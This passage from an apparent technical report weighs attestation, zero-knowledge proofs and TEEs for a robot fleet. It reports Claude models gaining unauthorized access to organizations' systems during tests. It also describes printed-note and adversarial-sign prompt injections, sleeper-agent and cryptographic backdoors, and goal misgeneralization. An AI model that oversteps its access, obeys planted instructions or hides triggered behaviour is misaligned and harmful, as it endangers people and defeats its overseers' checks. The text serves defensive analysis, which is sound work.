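Faster software would probably reduce zRA's times. *Hermes Seal* (2026) compares programs that make Groth16 proofs, the kind zRA uses. SnarkJS, written in JavaScript, took 300 milliseconds, and rapidsnark, written in C++, took 11. zRA's prototype uses SnarkJS, at least to generate its verifier. The same speedup would cut the Pi's proving time from 10.6 seconds to 0.4, but computing the intermediate values would still take 11.2 seconds. An optimized program does that step in 0.01 seconds on the laptop, so the Pi needs an equivalent for its own processor.

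Newer tests on Raspberry Pis also suggest times of around a second. In *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025), a Pi 5 made Groth16 proofs for an electronic vote in less than a second. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) reports that a Pi took 1.05 seconds to make a 384-byte Groth16 proof and 2.95 seconds to make a 69 KB STARK. However, the STARK took 3.81 seconds on an Apple M1, a much faster processor, so something other than the hardware must have affected those results. None of these tests used zRA's circuit.

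The choice of hash function can matter more than the processor. zRA uses Poseidon, which was designed for proofs, but TPMs and boot software usually use SHA-256. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compared 15 proof systems on an Apple M1. The fastest proof of a Poseidon hash of 16 numbers took 3.9 milliseconds, while the fastest proof of a SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes took 103 milliseconds. The system that produced that SHA-256 proof needed about 5 seconds on phones. Many of the systems use 2 to 10 GB of memory, and seven of the 15 prove that a calculation is correct but don't hide its inputs.

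Operators of a fleet that stays in service for ten years may also have to plan for quantum computers, which could eventually break both ECDSA and Groth16. Gillot and colleagues found that ML-DSA, a replacement signature scheme, is about as fast and energy-efficient as today's elliptic-curve methods. Its signatures take up 2.4 to 4.6 KB. They advise against using SLH-DSA, another replacement, to sign on small devices. Groth16 proofs are harder to replace, because only two of the 15 systems in the 2026 comparison combine secrecy, resistance to quantum computers and the usual 128-bit security level, and their proofs range from 388 KB to 12 MB.

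### Hashing a whole firmware image inside a proof

A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. A designer could load the firmware into one and prove that its hash is on the approved list. Starknet's *Benchmarks Report* (2025) shows how slow this is. It includes times for proving the SHA-256 hash of 512 KiB of data, a plausible size for the motor board's firmware, on a 48-CPU server without a GPU.

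| System | Proving time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| S-two | 43 s | 64 GB |
| SP1 | 234 s | 50 GB |
| OpenVM | 394 s | 25 GB |
| RISC Zero | 2,825 s | 9 GB |

S-two comes from the company behind Starknet, so an independent test would be a better basis for ranking the four. The other three had built-in support for SHA-256 in this test and took longer without it. No robot could run any of them at this size, and OpenVM and RISC Zero would miss the five-minute deadline even on the server. S-two would take about 13 days to prove the hashing of the 14 GB of model weights in 512 KiB pieces.

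The work would also be wasted, because an intruder can feed the zkVM a saved copy of the approved firmware. The proof should cover only the measurement that the root of trust signed.

Even this smaller job has a minimum proving time in a zkVM. *Prezta* (2026), a design for proving that someone is authorized to use a service, reports 3.8 seconds for an empty program in RISC Zero, because the system pads every program to a minimum length. Most of Prezta's proving time goes to this padding and to checking an RSA signature. A TPM key that uses ECDSA may be a better choice. On the M1, three of the faster systems in the 2026 comparison proved an ECDSA signature in 0.35 to 2.35 seconds. The complete statement also needs a certificate check and a path through the approved list, which would add time and memory.

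### Proving one decision every five minutes

FlashProve cannot run the fleet's model if that model is dense, but its figures give a rough idea of the computing resources provable inference would need. According to Help Net Security, it processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. The host computer needs about 290 GB of memory, so the robot would have to send its recorded inputs to a data centre.

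Each proof takes 1,024 / 110 = 9.3 seconds of GPU time. One H100 can therefore make 32 proofs every 5 minutes, so the fleet needs about 310 H100s. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour each, they would cost $18,600 a day, or about $680 per robot per year. A robot would wait longer than 9.3 seconds for its proof, because FlashProve's benchmark handles requests in batches of 24, and a batch takes almost 4 minutes at 110 tokens a second.

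The proofs for one robot add up to 5.4 GB a day. A customer with 50 robots would have to download 270 GB a day to check every proof.

The customer can use far fewer machines by checking proofs in parallel. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, but only 21 seconds on a single thread. A 24-thread machine that checks one proof at a time can serve about 18 robots (300 / 17). If it checks 24 proofs at once, each on its own thread, it can serve about 340 (24 × 300 / 21). The whole fleet then needs 30 such machines instead of 567. This assumes that parallel checks don't slow each other down by competing for memory, which the customer should test.

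FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to prepare the model for some 16 million requests, which the fleet would use up in less than six days. The preparation time is no obstacle, but if each preparation produces a new commitment, the safety assessor has to sign a new one every week.

The budget below is for one report every 5 minutes, assuming that an H100 draws 700 watts and that a signed report takes no longer to check than a SCRAPS report.

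| | Signed report | zRA proof on a Pi Zero 2W | FlashProve proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make one | About 0.15 s | 21.8 s | 9.3 s on an H100 |
| Energy per robot per day | 0.004 Wh | 1.2 Wh | 520 Wh |
| Data per robot per day | 0.3 MB | 0.2 MB | 5.4 GB |
| Extra hardware to make the fleet's reports | None | None | 310 H100s |
| Hardware to check the fleet's reports | Up to 2 processor cores | Less than 1 core | 30 machines with 24 threads |

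### Why the published speeds cannot be ranked

Proving speeds for language models are also available for two other systems. Gailly and colleagues give figures for DeepProve. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* collects those of Attestable, a start-up that calls its results "alpha" and, according to Infobae, has not published its code.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Time to check a proof |
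|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 17 to 21 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 | 0.16 to 0.65 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s |

DeepProve reaches 31 tokens a second when several machines share the work.

FlashProve and Attestable, each using one H100, prove work at similar rates after adjusting for model size. If Gemma 4 31B, the model tested with Attestable, uses all of its parameters for each token, Attestable proves work with 1.6 to 2.4 trillion parameters a second and FlashProve with 1.9 trillion. On that assumption, FlashProve looks about twice as fast as Attestable's slower speed largely because its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token. Attestable also handled sequences of up to 16,000 tokens, for which some parts of the calculation take more computation.

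The systems also prove different things: FlashProve by default checks one generated token, while DeepProve checks them all. This may have little effect on speed, because Ticong reports that checking every token of the reply did not measurably change FlashProve's speed. But FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens a second also counts every token in the prompt.

Overhead figures depend on the baseline. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, but Ticong notes that this figure uses vLLM's prompt processing as the baseline. A GPU can process the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate a reply one token at a time, so the overhead would be smaller compared with generating replies. The arithmetic behind such figures is also worth checking. noze found that a 2026 paper, *The Cost of Intelligence*, reports an overhead of about 1,000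 times for proving a small network, although the two durations it gives differ by a factor of 75.

Infobae, citing Anthropic's paper, reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, while FlashProve would need 9 seconds for the same task. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the gap between proving and running a model as closing over the past two years, and real-time proofs for the largest models as increasingly plausible. An operator should redo this budget every year, preferably with measurements on its own model.

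### Ten decisions a second

If the robot's model chooses an action 10 times a second, proving every decision at FlashProve's speed would take 93 H100s per robot, or about 930,000 for the fleet. Even if the GPU time per proof fell in proportion to the number of active parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model would still need 38 H100s per robot. Each robot would generate 16 TB of proofs a day, and the fleet would use up the 39-minute preparation in less than 3 minutes.

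Even if proofs took a hundredth of the compute, every robot would still need almost a whole H100. The proof would probably also arrive too late to stop a dangerous movement.

Keeping signed records and making proofs only on request takes much less computation and storage. If the compressed camera images for one decision take up 45 KB, a robot records 39 GB a day, and 30 days fit on a 2 TB drive. The model must receive the images after compression, or the record will not match its input. Proving the 10 seconds before an injury means proving 100 decisions, which takes about 16 minutes on one H100 and produces 1.9 GB of proofs.

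In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) also conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, after comparing them with TEEs, sampling and other alternatives.

### Proving a random 1% of decisions

Proofs on demand don't help if nobody knows that something went wrong. The verifier could instead request proofs for randomly chosen decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe IMMACULATE, a design that proves a random share of a model's answers and links the rest in a chain of hashes, so the provider cannot rewrite an old answer without breaking the chain. The overhead rises in proportion to the share of answers proved.

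If the verifier selects each decision with 1% probability and an intruder alters m decisions, the chance of selecting at least one altered decision is 1 − 0.99^m.

| Altered decisions | Duration | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 1% |
| 20 | 2 s | 18% |
| 69 | 7 s | 50% |
| 299 | 30 s | 95% |

The choice of which records to check must come after the robot has committed to them, as in other sampled checks. The verifier must also treat a missing record as a failure, or the operator could delete any incriminating record.

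Proving one per cent of decisions means 8,640 proofs per robot per day, which take 22 hours on an H100. The fleet would need about 9,300 H100s, and the proofs would still miss most attacks that last only two seconds. By FlashProve's own comparison, the safety assessor could rerun the selected decisions instead in about a seventieth of the GPU time.

Sampling detects more for the same compute when changes last longer. One randomly timed proof per robot per day takes 26 hours of GPU time across the whole fleet, or just over one H100 running continuously. That proof exposes a different model that runs all day. If the model runs for only an hour, the chance of catching it on one robot is 1 in 24, or about 4%. But if an operator swaps the model on 100 robots for that hour, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (23/24)^100, or almost 99%.

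### When to buy a TEE report instead

A TEE can cover every decision by running the model, hashing each input and command, and signing the hashes once a second. This adds little to the cost of running the model, but the robot needs a processor with a large enough TEE. A proof every 5 minutes costs $680 a year, so if that processor costs $300 more, it pays for itself in less than six months.

The technology is also available now. noze cites Google's Private AI Compute, which runs models in TEEs and gives a server its credentials only after checking its attestation. But noze also points out that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protection.

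A TEE report is therefore the better choice when an operator is worried about network intruders, or when the model runs in a data centre whose owner everyone trusts. A customer who suspects the operator has less reason to rely on the report, because it depends on a key that the operator may be able to extract. For that customer a proof is worth its cost, especially when a decision is disputed or the customer is not allowed to see the weights.

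The customer could also ask for both: a TEE report on every decision, and one proof per robot per day for a record the verifier picks at random. An operator with a stolen key could still sign a false record, but if the verifier picked that record, the operator could not prove that the approved model had produced the command. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the daily proofs would cost about $2.40 per robot per year. The fleet would first need a proof system that can handle its model and keep the weights secret.

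## How approved software can still behave badly

A robot can drive into someone even when its hashes match, none of its reports are missing, and each proof confirms that the approved model computed the command.

Attestation shows that the robot runs the release that passed the assessor's tests, so it should perform as well if someone repeats them. The assessor may still have chosen the wrong tests, misread the results or failed to foresee some situation in the warehouse.

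Even well-chosen tests can miss rare failures. If a release fails on a fraction p of trips, the chance that n test trips all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A release that fails on 3 in 100,000 trips therefore has a 5% chance of completing 100,000 test trips without a failure. If each of the 10,000 robots makes 50 trips a day, that failure rate means an average of 15 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test trips resemble real ones, which an attacker can prevent.

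### Instructions on a piece of paper

Anyone who can put a note in front of a robot's camera can try to give the robot orders. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models that take in both images and text. Each model received a photo of a robot arm's workspace and a command, such as to place a fruit in the blue basket, and had to name the item to pick up and the basket to use. The photo also showed a printed note. Twenty versions of the note were written to change the plan, and a control version read "Have a nice day!"

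| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "Default fruit basket" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Order from a claimed authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Control | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of trials in which the model did what the note's author wanted, and the ranges cover three wordings of the command. New sorting rules in the note worked only when the command already contained a sorting rule. Spelling out the rule gave the note something to replace, though an operator might expect it to help.

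In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the model had read and obeyed it. The figures from Samarakoon and colleagues imply that Qwen obeyed about 21% of the notes it mentioned, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. This contradicts their claims that Qwen did better because it paid less attention to text in the scene, and that it always complied when it mentioned a note.

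Every attack failed when all text in the photo was covered before the model received it, but a warehouse robot that has to read shelf labels can't use this defence. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 0.3% for Gemini but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o. The study used still photos and did not move a robot arm, and newer models may respond differently.

An attacker can also search for a sign that misleads the model. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues optimized the wording and colours of signs and tested printed copies with a small robotic vehicle. Another vehicle stood directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. Given pictures from the robotic vehicle's camera, GPT-4o wrongly ordered it to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign beside the other vehicle. In one answer,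 the model identified the risk of a collision but still ordered the vehicle forward because the sign suggested this was safe.

The attackers in these experiments did not modify the software, so even provable inference would only confirm that the model really produced the harmful command. With a cryptographically signed record of the image, an investigator could at least see the sign.

Cryptography is more effective against an attacker on the network. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attacker who intercepts the traffic between a robot and a remote model and changes the sensor data sent to the model or the commands sent back. Signatures on the images and commands would expose both changes, but they would not expose a deceptive sign in the camera's view, because the image of it would also carry a valid signature.

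A warehouse is easier to protect than a street. Burbano and colleagues point out that a robot on a street can't identify in advance whose instructions it should accept. A warehouse operator can require all instructions to arrive through an authenticated channel and train the model to treat printed text only as labels. The motor board's fixed limits on speed and stopping distance also apply whatever commands the model outputs.

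### Backdoors that the approval covers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone can switch on with a particular input, called the trigger. If the model already contains a backdoor when the assessor approves it, the backdoor becomes part of the approved version that attestation checks for, so a robot would fail the check if someone removed it.

Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this danger in 2024 with language models they called sleeper agents. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), these models behaved helpfully during evaluation but harmfully in response to a cue as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt. A robot with such a backdoor could pass every test in December and become dangerous in January. Even the hash of the prompt template would stay the same, because the program fills in the date later.

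The experiment shows that an assessor can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove these backdoors. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, it doesn't show how common they are in commercial models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also concludes that ordinary safety training is unreliable for this, but adds that a more specialized training method has improved removal even when the trigger is unknown.

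Detection has improved too. A model may memorize its poisoned training examples, so Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner lets the model write freely and searches the text for triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the robots' model.

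The scanner has more trouble when the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the free-writing step on a model with a backdoor connected to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to it.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released scanner on 18 models that had been poisoned to produce biased content on a whole type of task, without an explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median detection score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. Fragments of the biased content appeared in the text the scanner extracted from all 18, so a person reading that text might have noticed the poisoning. An assessor should therefore run such a scanner but not treat a negative result as proof that the model is clean.

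Another approach is to monitor the model's internal values as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites detectors that recognized when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, without needing to know the trigger. They scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. However, those tests used models with deliberately planted backdoors, and an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to train the model to evade it.

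Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes a model that checks the fine details of its input for a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output its trainer chose. Otherwise, it behaves like an ordinary model. Nobody without the private key can produce an input with a valid signature, so no practical amount of testing will reveal a difference.

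An assessor who has the weights might still find the part of the backdoor that checks signatures. For certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a second backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect even with all the weights, under a common cryptographic assumption. Their proof doesn't extend to large models trained in the usual way, but it is a good reason for a customer to ask who trained the model and who could change the training data, as well as how the model did in tests.

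### Goals that matched only in training

A model can learn the wrong goal even if no one has planted anything in it. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the intended one. The robot that learned to stop for high-visibility vests instead of people is an invented example.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies.

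Average scores can conceal this. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59% of levels with a new coin position, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, 59% might pass for partial success. Likewise, an assessor testing whether the robots stop for people needs to know how often they would have stopped for some other reason.

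More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The remedy for the vest problem is therefore to include people in ordinary clothes in the training data, but someone first has to notice that they are missing.

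A rare case can also be present in the training data but have little effect on the average score. If visitors without vests appear in one of every 10,000 scenes, a robot that always fails to stop for them can still succeed in 99.99% of scenes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that concentrates on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralization in cases where training for the best average score doesn't. In the experiments, it was more robust but did not always find the ideal solution. It can also only work on situations that the designers' simulator can produce.

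Models that control robots make similar mistakes, at least in simulation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on tasks such as picking up a can of alphabet soup. When told to pick up tomato sauce instead, which was in the same scene, the models tended to pick up the soup anyway, and their success rate fell almost to zero. OpenVLA-OFT, which had completed 97% of the standard tasks, did about as well as before on one group of tasks when given no instruction.

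*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot model that correctly grasps a bowl but sets it down where the plate was during training. Fei and colleagues think such models have learned fixed links between scenes and movements, which is a simpler explanation than a wrong goal. Either way, the assessor has the same problem, because a model can easily pass the standard tests without following the instruction.

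The order of training matters as well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one shape and then another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs set aside for checking. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even when the new goal did not share the preferred feature.

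These mazes are much simpler than a warehouse, but a manufacturer that retrains its model to stop for everyone should not assume that the old preference for vests is gone. The assessor should ask for the training history as well as the final weights, and test for both the old goal and the new one.

### What the model has read since it started

A model's output depends on its weights and on its context, the text and images it has received so far. The hash of the weights stays the same throughout a shift, but by the tenth hour the context may contain thousands of observations that no assessor has seen.

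Some designs leave even more of the system unmeasured. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a TEE measures a public safety filter, and the developer then loads a private AI agent that the hash doesn't cover. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the TEE might bypass the filter, and suggest loading only prompts and other non-executable material. This restriction protects the filter's code, but a prompt can still change what the model does, just as the false note about aisle 7 can.

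A model can act very differently from what its developer expected even when there is no sign of tampering. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests, and Anthropic later reported a fourth incident. The reports attribute the incidents to a misconfiguration that left internet access open and, in the later and more critical assessment, to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had altered the models, so an integrity check would have flagged nothing.

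In its follow-up, Anthropic also tested the effect of context by showing separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual results that the model had received during its incident, without the preceding text. The copies were much more likely to recognize a real system than the original had been. The weights and the evidence were the same, but the copies had not spent hours on a task whose instructions ruled out internet access.

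Anthropic is assessing its own models here, and the independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the incidents separately. For the robot fleet, the experiment suggests that testing with an empty context is not enough. The assessor should also start some tests from the recorded context of a robot late in its shift. As with saved notes, clearing the context limits the problem, but the robot then forgets which aisle it has just found blocked.

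### Why nobody can simply prove that the model behaves well

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the best-known obstacle to a mathematical proof of good behaviour, which a customer might reasonably ask for instead of more tests. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

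No checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever send a robot the command "full speed". If one could, then for any program P that only calculates, we could build a new program that runs P to the end and then sends "full speed". The new program would send the command exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

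The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. It also doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights and inputs of limited size, which always finishes after a known number of steps. The assessor could in principle try every input to such a network, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.

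Verification programs avoid this by reasoning about ranges of inputs. Suppose a tiny network calculates a robot's speed in metres per second from its distance d to an obstacle, in metres:

speed = max(0, d − 1) − max(0, d − 3)

The assessor wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.5 when the obstacle is within 1.5 metres. At these distances, the second term is always 0. The first term is 0 up to 1 metre, and beyond that it equals d − 1, which is at most 0.5. These two cases prove the limit for every distance in the range.

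Each such max(0, …) unit can double the number of cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking networks of these units is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their solver, Reluplex, verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. These networks have up to 2^300 cases, but the solver could rule out most of them without examining each one.

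Newer solvers can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually proving that slight changes to a particular picture don't alter the result. The robot's model has 7 billion parameters, and many of its calculations are harder to bound than a max unit.

A faster solver would still need a precise statement to prove. The approvers want the robot to stop if there is a person in the aisle, but nobody can write down which combinations of an image's 150,528 numbers show a person. They could let a second network define "person", but if both networks had learned to recognize vests rather than people, the proof would succeed and the robot would still hit the visitor in the dark coat. Proving that small changes to an image don't affect the network's answer doesn't help either, because the original answer may be wrong.

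Examples can't fully replace the missing definition, because two goals, such as "stop for people" and "stop for vests", can lead to the same behaviour throughout training but to very different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this case.

Formal proof is more promising for the small programs around the model. A rule such as "If the distance sensor reports an object within 1.5 metres, the board cuts power to the motors within 50 milliseconds" is precise enough to check against the motor firmware and its timing. The sensor still has to detect the visitor, but the rule does not depend on how the model interprets the scene. Attestation is especially valuable here because a matching hash shows that the robot has the exact firmware the proof covers.

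### What integrity is still worth

A manufacturer could fairly object that all of this asks too much of attestation, which was only meant to detect altered software. An intruder who removes the speed limit or an operator who quietly reinstalls last year's model can also hurt people, even in ordinary situations. Without integrity checks, even excellent safety tests provide little assurance about the robot in the aisle, because it may not be running the software that passed them.

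Knowing the version also makes a failure easier to investigate. Because Anthropic knew which model was involved in each incident, it could restart that model at chosen points in the record and change what the model saw. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models are probably an improvement, though Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

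After an injury in the warehouse, the assessor could do the same with the robot's recorded images and the release it was running at the time. If the release is at fault, the operator can identify every robot running it and withdraw them together. A matching report also makes it harder for the manufacturer to blame the accident on unauthorized changes by the operator.

If all 10,000 robots run the same model, a printed sign that deceives one of them will probably deceive the others. An operator should therefore introduce a new release in a few warehouses first, even if the assessor has approved it for all of them.

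The greater danger is that people read too much into a successful check. Jin and colleagues detected every change in their simulated tampering tests, but the content filter they were protecting caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test data. They warn developers not to advertise such a proof as showing that a system is safe. The gate in the customer's warehouse should therefore display "approved release installed" and the version number instead of "safe".

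## Tying evidence about behaviour to the approved software

A gate display that reads "approved release installed" is useful only because someone tested that release. The argument from those tests to the behaviour of the robot in the aisle has five premises. In these premises, V is the release and C is its configuration, which includes the system prompt, the speed limit and the type of camera.

1. Release V passed a set of tests in configuration C.
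2. The testers ran the tests as described and did not leave out bad results.
3. The tests included the kinds of situation in which a robot could hurt someone.
4. Conditions in the warehouse resemble those in the tests.
5. This robot runs release V in configuration C.

If all five are true, this robot will probably behave about as well as the tests suggest. Remote attestation provides evidence only for the last one.

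The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Scaramuzza and colleagues cite as a warning, shows that test results can mislead even when the right software is installed. The engine software recognized official tests and reduced emissions while they lasted. Attestation would have passed every car, because the cars ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory. A robot's model could likewise respond to something that appears only in the test hall, so the assessor should also run unannounced tests in working warehouses.

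Newer methods apply attestation to the tests themselves, which lets a customer check the first premise and part of the second.

### Running the tests inside a TEE

The manufacturer doesn't want the assessor to copy the weights. The assessor doesn't want the manufacturer to see the test scenes, because it could train the next release on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, solve this by running the tests in a TEE:

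1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair, and signs a report containing the image's measurement and the public key.
2. The manufacturer and the assessor each check this report. The manufacturer then sends the weights, and the assessor the test program and data, encrypted so that only the TEE can read them.
3. The TEE hashes everything it receives and runs the tests in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the hashing.
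4. It signs a record that ties the hashes of the weights, the test program and the test data to one overall result, and publishes the record in a public log.

A customer can later compare the weights' hash in the log with the one in the robot's attestation report. If they match, the result applies to the model on that robot. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use for self-driving cars. After an accident, the operator could show a court that the model controlling the car had been audited.

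Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with an 8-billion-parameter model, slightly larger than the robots', on 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The TEE had no GPU and processed 1.84 tokens a second, while a GPU outside a TEE processed 202. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, which is 48 times as much. The 21.7 figure matches the cost on an ordinary processor without a TEE. At these rates, a test of 10 million tokens would cost only $580 but take one machine two months. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with a TEE to reduce the overhead to about five times.

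The signature ties a score to the test that produced it, but does not make the score precise. The same compressed model answered 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly on three machines, because it chose its words partly at random. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. A one-point difference between signed scores is therefore too small to give a customer reason to prefer one release to another.

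Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the TEE. Their protocol lets a developer test the compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. The record doesn't show that the two behave alike. The full model, running on the GPU with a longer context, scored 58.9%. The robots' 14 GB model fits into the memory of a data-centre GPU, so the assessor can test the exact file that the fleet will receive.

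A TEE can replay recorded images or run a simulator, but it can't observe a robot braking on a wet floor. For physical trials, the customer still depends on the assessor's staff to measure honestly and sign what they measured.

### Certifying a property of secret software

When a customer cannot see the manufacturer's firmware, a matching hash confirms only that something with that hash is running, and the customer has to take the manufacturer's word for the rest (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

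Imamura's remedy uses two programs, each in a TEE. A *builder* compiles the secret source code and signs a record of the source's hash and the finished program's hash. An *auditor* runs analysis tools on the same source and signs a record of the source's hash and the tools' findings. The customer then has three documents to compare:

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Robot's attestation report | Program hash |
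| Builder's record | Program hash and source hash |
| Auditor's record | Source hash and findings |

If the hashes agree, the findings apply to the program on the robot, although the customer has seen neither the source nor the program. One finding might be that the motor firmware always checks the speed limit before setting the motor current. The builder and the auditor must be public, so that anyone can compute their measurements. Otherwise, the customer has to trust whoever wrote the builder and the auditor instead of the manufacturer.

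The value of a finding depends on the tool. A proof checker can establish that the firmware obeys a stated rule, while a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, can show only that nothing went wrong in the time allowed.

Imamura also warns that a manufacturer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. This matters most for tests with random outcomes. A release that has a 5% chance of passing such a test has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20). The customer should therefore name the tools and settings in advance, and the TEE should log the start of every test as well as the result. Keeping the test scenes secret also helps, because the manufacturer then can't practise on them privately beforehand.

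The records stay valid until the chip maker withdraws its trust in the version of the TEE that signed them. The manufacturer then has to repeat the build and the audit. If the new build differs from the old one by even a single byte, the manufacturer must also reinstall the firmware on all 10,000 robots, which is a good reason to use reproducible builds.

So far, Imamura has built only a small part of this, a prototype that runs inside a TEE, scans a Python script for syntax errors and common security flaws, and signs the findings. For model weights, Imamura only outlines a signed benchmark score, similar to the tests by Schnabl and colleagues. The method suits the motor firmware better than the model, because no analysis tool can determine from the model's 7 billion weights whether a robot stops for people.

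### Proving a test score in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof could support a test result without relying on a chip maker. The manufacturer would commit to the weights, the assessor would commit to the test scenes, and the manufacturer would prove a statement such as:

*The committed model gives an acceptable command on at least 9,990 of the 10,000 committed scenes.*

ZKMLOps, the framework by Scaramuzza and colleagues, includes accuracy and fairness scores among the things zero-knowledge proofs could cover, but its experiments prove only single model outputs. Proving a score means proving the model's output on every test scene and then proving that the results were counted correctly.

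In those experiments, a proof took 0.6 seconds for a model with 110 parameters and about 7.8 seconds for image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million. At the slower rate, proofs for 10,000 scenes would take almost 22 hours. The largest classifier performs 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, but Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the proving time didn't rise because the software padded all the classifiers to the same circuit size. They also timed each one only once. These figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating proving times for larger models.

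FlashProve's speed is a better guide for the fleet. At 9.3 seconds of GPU time per proof, 100,000 test scenes would take 258 hours on one H100, or about $650 at $2.50 an hour. That is affordable for a test that the assessor runs once per release, though proving ten decisions a second would be far too expensive. FlashProve's limits on the type of model and how much of an answer it checks remain an obstacle.

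Unlike a TEE, a proof also reveals the test scenes to the manufacturer, because whoever makes the proof needs both the scenes and the weights. The manufacturer should therefore commit to the weights before it receives the scenes, and the assessor should use new scenes for the next release.

Even a perfect proof of a model's score does not show that the operator is running that model. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the *deployment integrity gap* and recommend attesting the running system to close it.

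### Showing that a safeguard ran

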